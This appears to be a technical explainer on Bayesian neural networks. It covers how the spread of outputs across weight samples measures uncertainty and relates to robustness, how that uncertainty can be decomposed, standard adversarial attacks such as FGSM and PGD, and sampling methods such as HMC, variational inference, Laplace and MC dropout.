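# Bayesian neural networks and output spread across weight samples as a measure of prediction robustness

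## What is a Bayesian neural network, and what is its output spread?

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of single fixed values. The user can draw any number of weight settings from this distribution, and each setting gives an output for the same input. The standard deviation of those outputs is a common measure of how uncertain the prediction is. Many people also treat a small standard deviation as a sign that the prediction is robust, but whether it is depends partly on which of the several meanings of "robust" in machine learning they have in mind.

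### From one setting of the weights to many

A neural network is a function $f(x; w)$. The input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and the weights $w$ are the network's adjustable numbers, of which large models can have billions. The network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants (called biases, and counted here among the weights) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The last layer gives the output, which in regression is a quantity such as a temperature, and in classification is one probability for each class.

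Training fits the weights $w$ to a set $D$ of example inputs $x_i$ with known outcomes $y_i$. An optimisation algorithm changes the weights in small steps to reduce a loss function, which measures the mismatch between outputs and outcomes. This produces a single weight vector $\hat{w}$, and the prediction for a new input $x$ is $f(x; \hat{w})$. In regression, the prediction is a single number with no indication of whether the training set held thousands of similar inputs or none. A classifier outputs probabilities, but these also come from one setting of the weights and can be very high when the answer is wrong. In *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, a tutorial for practitioners, Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020) give this difficulty of quantifying uncertainty as the reason to use Bayesian statistics.

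$\hat{w}$ is also somewhat arbitrary. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in his lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, that training begins from random weights, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Both networks may fit the examples equally well. He illustrates the consequence with a model that learns a sine curve from inputs between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Outside that range, the model has no training data and its predictions are wrong. A single network would give no sign of this, while a model with a working uncertainty estimate shows a widening band around its predictions.

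### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics treats probability as a degree of belief and supplies a rule for revising it. Valdenegro-Toro's example is a test for an infection that 0.1% of people have. The test is right 80% of the time. After a positive result, the probability of infection is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.001}{0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.999} \approx 0.004,$$

or 0.4%. The positive test raises the probability fourfold, and it remains low because the infection was so rare to begin with.

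A Bayesian neural network applies the same rule to its weights:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)} \;\propto\; p(D \mid w)\, p(w).$$

The *prior* $p(w)$ is the distribution over weights before any data come in. Researchers have to choose it, and their choices vary. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a work on uncertainty-aware machine learning, uses a prior with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it centres the prior on the weights of an already trained network and uses a standard deviation of 0.05.

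The *likelihood* $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the observed outcomes if $w$ were the right weights. Suppose that the outcomes in a regression task scatter around the true values with normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\log p(D \mid w) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i; w)\big)^2 + \text{constant},$$

so the weights with the highest likelihood are the weights with the smallest squared error. Ordinary training looks for that one best point.

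The *posterior* $p(w \mid D)$ is the distribution over weights given the data. It gives high probability to settings that fit the examples and were reasonable under the prior. The posterior for a weight is narrow when the data determine its value closely, and wide when many values would do about equally well. The denominator in Bayes' rule, $p(D)$, is the sum of the numerator over every possible setting of the weights, which nobody can compute for a network of useful size. People therefore use approximate inference, and the choice of approximation affects the results.

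The approach dates to the early 1990s. MacKay showed how to put error bars on a network's weights and output in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), and argued in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (1992) that a classifier should average its output over the posterior. In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that became a book in 1996, Neal used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of sampling algorithms, to do this averaging.

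### The predictive mean and the output spread

To make a prediction, a Bayesian network combines the predictions of all settings of the weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

This predictive integral has as many dimensions as the network has weights, so it too is out of reach. The usual substitute is a Monte Carlo estimate, which means drawing $M$ weight samples $w_1, \dots, w_M$ from the posterior and averaging:

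$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m).$$

The average is a plain one, as in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors* (2024). Probable settings already turn up more often among the samples, so they need no extra weight. (The formula in Valdenegro-Toro's draft multiplies each term by $p(w_m \mid D)$ as well, which counts the posterior twice.)

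The same samples give the two numbers that matter most here. For one fixed input $x$, the computation runs as follows:

1. Draw a weight sample $w_m$ from the posterior, or from an approximation to it.
2. Run $x$ through the network with those weights and record the output $f(x; w_m)$.
3. Repeat until there are $M$ outputs.
4. Compute the *predictive mean*, $\mu(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_m f(x; w_m)$, and use it as the prediction.
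5. Compute the *output spread*, $s(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1} \sum_m \big(f(x; w_m) - \mu(x)\big)^2}$.

Suppose five weight samples give the outputs 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 for one input, and 0.5, 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.5 for another. The predictive mean is 2.0 for both inputs, but the spread is about 0.16 for the first and 1.27 for the second. For a classifier, the same steps apply to the probability of each class.

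Computing time grows with the number of samples, since $M$ samples require $M$ runs of the network. *probly* uses 100. With few samples, the estimated spread is rough. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, its typical relative error is about $1/\sqrt{2(M-1)}$, or 24% for ten samples and 7% for a hundred. More samples reduce this error but don't correct a poor approximation to the posterior. The spread also leaves out the noise in the outcomes themselves, which the full predictive distribution includes.

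In the algorithm above, the weights change from one run to the next and the input stays the same, so the spread measures how much the output depends on which plausible weights are used. Robustness, in all its usual senses, concerns what happens when the input changes.

### Three kinds of robustness

**Stability under small input changes.** A prediction should stay about the same when a photograph comes out slightly darker or a sensor reading is off by a fraction of a degree. An output is stable around $x$ if $|f(x') - f(x)|$ stays below some tolerance for all inputs $x'$ with $\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the *perturbation radius*. For a classifier, the chosen class usually has to stay the same. Researchers working with images often measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.01 then allows every pixel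 to shift by up to 0.01 at once.

**Reliability under distribution shift** means that a network stays accurate when the inputs in use differ from those in training, as when a classifier trained on daytime photographs has to work at night. A perturbation radius is of little help here, because the difference can be large and there is usually no original input to compare with. If the network doesn't stay accurate, its uncertainty score should at least rise as accuracy falls, so that a user can ignore the prediction or pass the case to a person.

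A network resists attack if an attacker can't cause an error by deliberately changing the input. If an output is stable for *every* input within a given radius, no attacker confined to that radius can succeed. But engineers often check stability with random noise or blur, and a network can pass thousands of these checks even though some nearby input would cause an error.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

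An adversarial example is an input slightly altered to make the network get it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that one could alter image classifiers' predictions at will with changes too small for people to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard illustration, in which a classifier correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye.

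*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the simplest explanation of how such a small change can have such a large effect. A single unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker who shifts every input by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$. These changes add up, so the total grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than $\epsilon$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and if all the weights have the same magnitude, their typical effect is only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, $n$ is 784, so the deliberate change has about 28 times the effect of the random one.

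Goodfellow and colleagues turned this idea into an attack on whole networks, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the loss $L$ on the correct answer $y$. In one step, the attacker changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a user relying on the network's probabilities would have had no warning.

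FGSM is built for speed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it does not look for the smallest change that works, and one large step can overshoot or miss a better direction. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ instead:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon \big( x^t + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(w, x^t, y)) \big).$$

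After each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient at the new point. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any result outside the radius back to the nearest allowed input. Attackers usually repeat the procedure from several random starting points and keep the most damaging result.

How close PGD comes to the worst case is an empirical question. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better, but conceded that such a search could miss isolated and much worse inputs. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision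 in Open Foundation Models* (2025). A network that withstands PGD has passed a hard test, but this does not prove that no harmful input exists.

### Why agreement between networks looks reassuring

A small output spread is a reason to trust a prediction because every weight sample is a network that fits the training data reasonably well. If a hundred such networks give nearly the same output, that output does not depend on the chance details of one training run and should be safe to rely on. If they disagree, the training data do not determine the answer.

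Versions of this idea are common in recent work. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which applies Bayesian methods to language models, equates a narrow posterior with high certainty and describes a distribution over weights as a way to get "more robust predictions". *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty* (Dayton, Bou Hamdan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for military use, says that Bayesian networks treat weights probabilistically to improve interpretability and robustness. Neither statement specifies the kind of robustness.

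A network can do well on one kind and badly on another. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) mixed handwritten digits, which the Bayesian network had learned to classify, with images from notMNIST, which it had not. It ranked the predictions by entropy, an uncertainty score that is high when the predictive probabilities are spread over many classes, and kept only the most certain ones. Without an attack, this worked well, since most of the remaining predictions were for digits. After an attack on the inputs, accuracy fell sharply no matter how strict the filter was.

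The argument from agreement also assumes that plausible networks make different mistakes, which may not be true. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reports that adversarial examples made for one network often caused errors in others, including networks with a different number of layers or different training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that averaging several models did not significantly reduce their vulnerability. These experiments used ordinary networks, so they do not show whether samples from a posterior behave the same way. But weight samples share one architecture and one training set, so they have even more in common than those networks did, and if they all make the same mistake, the spread will be small.

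## What does the standard deviation of sampled outputs measure, and what does it hide?

A prediction can be uncertain because the training data did not fully determine the network's weights. This is *model uncertainty*, or epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. A prediction can also be uncertain because the outcome itself is noisy or ambiguous, like a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9. This *data uncertainty*, or aleatoric uncertainty, remains even if the right weights are known. The output spread estimates only model uncertainty.

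### Splitting the variance

Let $Y$ be the outcome for a fixed input $x$. A network with weights $w$ predicts that outcomes will average $f_w$, and $\mu$ is the predictive mean. The distance between an outcome and $\mu$ then has two parts:

$$Y - \mu = (Y - f_w) + (f_w - \mu).$$

Now square both sides and average, first over the outcomes that one setting of the weights predicts and then over the weights. The cross term $2(Y - f_w)(f_w - \mu)$ drops out, because for any fixed $w$ the outcomes average to $f_w$. The result is the *law of total variance*:

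$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid w)\big]}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_w(f_w)}_{\text{model uncertainty}}.$$

The last term is the square of the output spread. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues derived this split for Bayesian networks in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), and suggested taking square roots because variances have squared units. But standard deviations don't add the way variances do. The two regression inputs in the previous section had spreads of 0.16 and 1.27. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.025} \approx 0.52$ for the first input and $\sqrt{0.25 + 1.625} \approx 1.37$ for the second. Taking 0.16 as the likely error on the first input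 would understate it by a factor of about three.

The network has to estimate the noise term or assume a value for it. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) assumes the same noise for every input in its experiments, so the total variance varies only with the spread. A model with constant noise can't represent a sensor that is noisier in some conditions than in others.

For a classifier, let $Y$ be 1 if a given class is correct and 0 if not. The output $f_w$ is then the probability $p_w$ of that class, and the variance of $Y$ for fixed weights is $p_w(1 - p_w)$. With $\bar{p}$ for the average probability, the law becomes

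$$\bar{p}(1 - \bar{p}) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[p_w(1 - p_w)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_w(p_w).$$

*Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) uses this version for two-class problems. For more classes, *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023) applies the formula to each class and adds up the results, optionally giving more important classes larger weights.

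### The same split with entropy

Most work on classification measures uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. The entropy of a set of class probabilities is $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, in bits. It is zero if one class has probability 1, and with two classes it reaches its maximum of one bit when both have probability 0.5. The entropy of the average prediction also splits in two:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p_w)\big]}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I(Y; w)}_{\text{model uncertainty}}.$$

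The *mutual information* $I(Y; w)$ is how much one would expect to learn about the weights from seeing the true label, if the posterior is right. It also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each sampled prediction to the mean prediction, which measures how much the two distributions differ. It can't be negative, and it is zero exactly when all the weight settings give the same probabilities.

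Under the first interpretation, mutual information is a natural guide for *active learning*, in which the learner chooses which examples people label. Depeweg and colleagues tested this on noisy curves and on a simulated system in which an agent that crosses the upper edge reappears at the lower one. In the simulation, data were scarcest in one corner, but model uncertainty was highest in another, where the jumps made the behaviour harder to learn. Model uncertainty therefore depends on more than the number of nearby training examples. After 150 rounds of labelling, choosing by mutual information gave a test log-likelihood (higher is better) of 1.18, compared with 0.57 for choosing by total entropy.

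### A two-class example

Suppose five weight samples all give a class the probability 0.6 for one input. For another input, they give 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The predictive mean is 0.6 in both cases, so the total uncertainty is the same.

| | All five samples give 0.6 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Data part of the variance | 0.24 | 0.104 |
| Model part of the variance | 0 | 0.136 |
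| Output spread | 0 | 0.37 |
| Total entropy (bits) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Expected entropy (bits) | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.45 |

For the second input, four samples have $p(1-p) = 0.09$ and one has 0.16, which average to 0.104. The squared distances from 0.6 are 0.09 three times, 0.25 and 0.16, which average to 0.136, and the two parts sum to 0.24 as they should. (These figures divide by $M$, the number of samples, so that the parts add up exactly. Dividing by $M - 1$, as in the earlier definition of the spread, gives 0.41 instead of 0.37.)

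The outputs for the first input have no spread, yet the predicted probability of error is 40%. A user who accepts every prediction with a small spread would accept this one. The lack of spread is still informative, since it indicates that more training data would not help. For the second input, two of the five networks predict the other class, and more data might resolve the disagreement.

### Spread on probabilities, logits and regression outputs

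A classifier computes its probabilities from *logits*, unbounded scores that the last layer produces for each class. With two classes, only the difference $z$ between the two logits matters. It equals the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The slope of this curve is $p(1-p)$. It is 0.25 at $z = 0$ but only about 0.0025 at $z = 6$, so a large change in the log-odds of a confident prediction barely changes the probability.

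If two weight samples give log-odds of 6 and 10, their probabilities are 0.9975 and 0.99995, with a standard deviation of 0.0012. Log-odds of −2 and 2 also differ by 4, but the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.38, about 300 times as large.

Both confident samples choose the same class, so their hidden disagreement is irrelevant for sorting photographs. But it is serious if an error would be a disaster, because their predicted chances of error are 1 in 404 and 1 in 22,000.

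A related problem affects rare classes. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, point out that the variance of a probability with mean $\mu$ can't exceed $\mu(1 - \mu)$. For a class with a mean probability of 0.01, it is therefore at most about 0.01, however much the networks disagree. They propose dividing by the mean, which gives each class $k$ the score

$$C_k = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_k)}{2\mu_k},$$

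and the sum of these scores approximates the mutual information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For the five mixed samples above, the sum is 0.28 nats and the exact value 0.31.

Toure and Stephens tested the score on 39,970 retinal photographs, using a Bayesian network that passed its least certain cases to a doctor. Averaged over different referral rates, scores for the classes that need treatment reduced the risk of missing such cases by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with plain variance. The score helps when at least some networks give the rare class a substantial probability. It does little for the samples at 6 and 10, because $C_k$ can never exceed half of the largest probability that any sample gives the class, which is only 0.0025 here.

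Taking the standard deviation of the logits avoids saturation but causes other problems. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 8 and 6. If one weight sample gives the first pair and another gives the second, the raw logits have a large spread although the predictions are identical. Using log-odds, or subtracting each sample's average logit from its logits, removes this spread. Even then, a large spread may reflect only how close to certainty the networks are.

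| Spread taken on | Possible values | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0 to 0.5 (dividing by $M$) | Shrinks near 0 and 1 |
| Log-odds | 0 upwards, no limit | Can be large when the probabilities hardly differ |
| Regression outputs | 0 upwards, in the units of the outcome | No natural scale for "small" |

Regression outputs usually don't saturate, since the last layer is linear. A spread of 0.5 degrees may be fine for a weather forecast and far too much for a chemical reactor, so the user has to compare the spread with the error that is acceptable in the application. A threshold chosen for one type of output can't be reused for another.

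### How many weight samples are enough?

The previous section gave the relative error of the measured spread $s$ as about $1/\sqrt{2(M-1)}$. This follows if the outputs are normally distributed with true standard deviation $\sigma$, because $(M-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ then has a chi-squared distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom and variance $2(M-1)$. The relative error of $s^2$ is therefore $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$, and that of $s$ is about half as large, since taking a square root halves a small relative error.

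With ten samples and a measured spread of 1, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread runs from about 0.7 to 1.8. With a hundred samples, it runs from 0.88 to 1.16. Ranking two inputs by their spreads makes little sense if the spreads differ by less than this uncertainty.

Many users have fewer than ten samples. *Deep ensembles*, which are sets of separately trained networks, are a common substitute for a posterior. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) write in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that these ensembles usually have only five to ten members because of the computation required, and warn that so few samples will tend to miss regions of low probability.

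The normal formula does not account for the chance that the samples all miss a rare part of the posterior. Suppose 98% of the posterior gives a class a probability of 0.95 and the other 2% gives it 0.05. The true standard deviation is 0.13, but ten samples will all come from the majority 82% of the time ($0.98^{10}$), and the measured standard deviation will then be zero. A hundred samples will still miss the minority 13% of the time.

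Mutual information estimated from few samples is also too low on average. Entropy is a concave function, so random error in the average prediction lowers the estimate of total entropy. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, reduce this bias with the *jackknife*, which recomputes the estimate with each sample left out in turn. For the five mixed samples, the jackknife raises mutual information from 0.45 to 0.56 bits. It also raises total entropy to 1.08 bits, above the 1-bit maximum for two classes, so the correction is only approximate.

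Christensen and colleagues also show that some combinations of data uncertainty and mutual information can't occur with a finite number of samples. With five samples, two classes and no data uncertainty, every network is completely certain of its class. The networks can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the mutual information can only be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. When the networks are nearly certain and all choose the same class, the estimated model uncertainty must be smaller than the estimated data uncertainty. The range of impossible combinations shrinks as the number of samples grows.

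### Is variance or mutual information the better measure?

Manchingal (2025) notes in *Epistemic Deep Learning* that work on Bayesian models tends to report mutual information and work on ensembles variance, which makes results hard to compare. Researchers also disagree about whether either is a sound measure of model uncertainty.

Wimmer and colleagues listed properties that a good uncertainty measure should have and argued that mutual information lacks several of them. One is that model uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance, which they represent by a uniform distribution over all probabilities from 0 to 1. The mutual information of this distribution is only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits count as data uncertainty. If half of the weight samples give probability 0 and the other half give 1, the mutual information is a full bit, although only two possibilities remain.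 They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

Wimmer and colleagues also propose that shifting all the sampled probabilities by the same amount should not change model uncertainty. Such a shift does change mutual information, which is 0.039 bits for probabilities spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 and 0.043 bits for those between 0.45 and 0.85. (Wimmer and colleagues give 0.08 for the second range, but a direct calculation does not reproduce this.) The effect is larger near 0 and 1. A spread of 0.05 gives almost three times as much mutual information around 0.9 as around 0.5.

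Sale and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original critique, proposed variance as the remedy, since it doesn't change under such shifts. But variance isn't highest for the uniform distribution either. The standard deviation is 0.29 for a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, but 0.5 when half the outputs are 0 and half are 1. The complaint that mutual information is higher for conflict than for ignorance therefore also applies to the output spread. Sale and colleagues regard the requirement that the uniform distribution score highest as controversial and hard to satisfy.

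Sale and colleagues proved that mutual information can't fall when the sampled predictions move further apart around the same mean. Wimmer and colleagues had claimed that it can, but their example fails because its two distributions have different means, 0.7 and 0.5. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) still repeats the incorrect claim among its reasons for choosing variance, and Toure and Stephens repeat it when describing the exact measure.

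In practice, the choice seems to matter little. Sale and colleagues used both measures to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images in four pairs of datasets. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one. The two measures' scores differed by at most 0.013, and each did better on two pairs. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) develops the class-by-class approach further.

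Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, explain why the measures are so close. Both are forms of the law of total variance, with squared error as the loss in one case and logarithmic loss in the other. For two classes with all sampled probabilities between $\varepsilon$ and $1 - \varepsilon$, they prove that

$$2\operatorname{Var}(p) \le I \le \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)},$$

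with $I$ in nats. The two measures can't differ much unless some probabilities are close to 0 or 1. They also show that, among the measures in this family, only those based on squared error are unaffected by shifts. A user who cares about logarithmic loss has a reason to accept the shift effect, so a list of desirable properties can't settle the matter alone.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

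A more serious objection to both splits is that the data part is an average over the current weight samples, so it depends on what the network has learned so far. Wimmer and colleagues increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images, which should leave the true noise unchanged. In three of four combinations of dataset and method, the estimate of data uncertainty started high and fell as the training set grew.

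They also reduced the image resolution to as low as 3 by 3 pixels. Accuracy collapsed and data uncertainty rose, but mutual information mostly stayed low and nearly constant, though they had expected some increase. A low value is defensible, because training on more blurred images might not help, but it means model uncertainty can stay small while accuracy collapses.

Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles with 4 to 41 million weights per network. Both kinds of uncertainty were smaller in the larger networks, and mutual information fell to about 20% of the total. The larger networks were also more accurate, so part of the fall in uncertainty may be justified. But the limits on finite samples also lower mutual information's share, and a threshold chosen for a small network may not suit a large one.

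Some evidence suggests that model uncertainty and data uncertainty can be separated. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that variance across an ensemble tracked the model's errors, while a separately learned score tracked disagreement between human annotators. The second result held only where the data included annotators' disagreement, which most datasets lack. *probly* recommends datasets with several annotators per example because their votes provide a direct check on data uncertainty. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) defines model uncertainty as the variance of sampled predictions and introduces "epistemic calibration" to test it.

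The benefits for active learning are less clear than early experiments suggested. In the *probly* benchmark, choosing examples by total uncertainty worked at least as well as choosing by model uncertainty, possibly because total uncertainty includes data uncertainty, which is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are useful. On the benchmark's tabular data, most methods did no better than random choice.

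Alamri and colleagues avoid calling mutual information "epistemic" because nothing in its formula refers to future data, so more data is not guaranteed to reduce it. They report that other researchers have questioned the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and that Sale and colleagues defended it in 2026 by attributing the failures to particular mathematical frameworks.

Their own analysis also includes the distance between the average prediction and the truth, which neither split contains. If five weight samples all give a class a probability of 0.6 and its real probability is 0.1, the spread is zero but the squared error of the average is 0.25. No calculation on the outputs alone can detect this error, however many samples the user draws.

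## How are weights sampled, and how much does the spread depend on the method?

Methods for drawing weight samples make different assumptions and need different amounts of computing resources, and they can give very different spreads for the same data and input.

A model with a single weight makes the differences easy to see, because its exact posterior takes one line to compute. Let $f(x; w) = wx$, and suppose that all $N$ training inputs equal 1 and that the outcomes have normal noise of variance 1. With $\bar{y}$ for the average outcome,

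$$\log p(D \mid w) = -\frac{N}{2}(w - \bar{y})^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Under a flat prior, which favours no value of $w$, the posterior is a normal distribution with mean $\bar{y}$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{N}$. The output spread at $x = 1$ is 0.1 after 100 observations and 0.01 after 10,000.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape. The height of the landscape is $U(w) = -\log[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)]$, so the valleys are the regions of high posterior probability. Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025), in *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, set out the algorithm, which in its simplest form runs as follows:

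1. Draw a random momentum $r$ from a normal distribution.
2. Simulate the particle's motion for a fixed time, in many small steps. Each step requires the gradient of $U$ over the whole training set.
3. Compute the energy $H = U(w) + \frac{1}{2} r^\top r$ at the start and at the end. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise keep the old ones.
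4. Record the weights and go back to step 1. Discard the earliest samples, which still depend on the starting point.

HMC uses only differences in energy, so the intractable $p(D)$ cancels. Exact motion would conserve energy, and step 3 corrects the error from moving in finite steps. HMC makes no assumption about the posterior's shape, and its samples approach the exact posterior if it runs long enough.

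Running HMC for long enough is difficult because it takes so much computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on a 20-layer image classifier, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each weight sample took 70,248 gradient computations over 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. The three chains, from which they kept 720 samples, took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. Larger steps would have needed less computation, but making them 50 times as large cut the acceptance rate from 72% to 12.5%.

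Even then, nobody can prove that the chains found every important region. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variance across all chains with the variance within each chain. The two were close for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, although some individual weights differed greatly between chains. This is encouraging for the output spread, which is calculated from the predictions.

### Mean-field variational inference

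Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The user picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$ and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. *Bayes by Backprop*, which Blundell and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses the *mean-field* family, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains. Each weight $w_j$ has its own normal distribution with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, independent of all the others. Training maximises the *evidence lower bound*:

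$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] - \text{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big) = \log p(D) - \text{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced in the previous section. The first expression is computable, and it is higher when the weights fit the data and lower when $q$ is further from the prior. In the second expression, $\log p(D)$ doesn't depend on $q$, so maximising the bound minimises the divergence from the posterior.

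In each training step, the algorithm draws standard normal numbers $\varepsilon_j$, sets $w_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$, and computes the loss on a small batch of examples. It then adjusts every $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ by gradient descent. This doubles the number of parameters to learn, but the method works for networks of any size that ordinary training can handle. After training, drawing a new weight sample takes almost no computation.

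In the one-weight model, the part of the objective that depends on $\sigma$ is $-\frac{N}{2}\sigma^2 + \log \sigma$. It is largest at $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{N}$, so the method recovers the exact answer. With two weights, the method can be badly wrong, because it treats the weights as independent and so can't represent correlation between them.

Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of two thermometer readings, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the readings were almost always equal in training. The data determine $w_1 + w_2$ well but $w_1 - w_2$ poorly. Let each weight have a posterior standard deviation of 1, and let their correlation be −0.9. The closest mean-field distribution gives each weight a variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$.

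| Input | Exact spread | Mean-field spread |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in training | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| (1, −1), unlike training | 1.95 | 0.62 |

The mean-field spread is the same for both inputs, so it is 38% too large where data are plentiful and less than a third of the right size where they are missing. This may explain why descriptions of variational inference conflict. Textbooks usually warn that it underestimates uncertainty, but Thiagarajan and colleagues write that it tends to overestimate uncertainty compared with HMC. They add that the estimates often fail to rise where data are sparse, as happens here.

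### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network, whose weights $\hat{w}$ should be at a peak of the posterior. It measures how sharply the log posterior curves there. If $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $-\log p(w \mid D)$ at $\hat{w}$, the approximate posterior is a normal distribution with mean $\hat{w}$ and covariance $A^{-1}$. The user can sample weights from it. If the output is roughly linear in the weights near $\hat{w}$, there is also a formula that needs no samples:

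$$s(x)^2 \approx g^\top A^{-1} g, \qquad g = \nabla_w f(x; \hat{w}).$$

In the one-weight model, the second derivative is $N$, which gives the exact spread of $1/\sqrt{N}$.

The method suits networks that are already trained, but $A$ has one entry for every pair of weights. For 11.2 million weights, that is about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ entries, or 500 terabytes at four bytes each. Users therefore keep only the diagonal or only the blocks within each layer, or treat only part of the network as uncertain. Keeping only the diagonal discards correlations, with the same consequences as for the thermometers.

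The approximation also covers only the area around one solution. Izmailov and colleagues plotted the posterior on a plane through three samples from a single HMC chain and saw what looked like three separate peaks. They expect normal approximations with a single peak to miss many good solutions.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off random units of a network at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Normally, all units are active when the network makes predictions. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving dropout on. Each random pattern of active units then counts as a weight sample, and the spread is the standard deviation of the network's outputs over several patterns. The method has become very popular because it works on networks already trained with dropout, without retraining.

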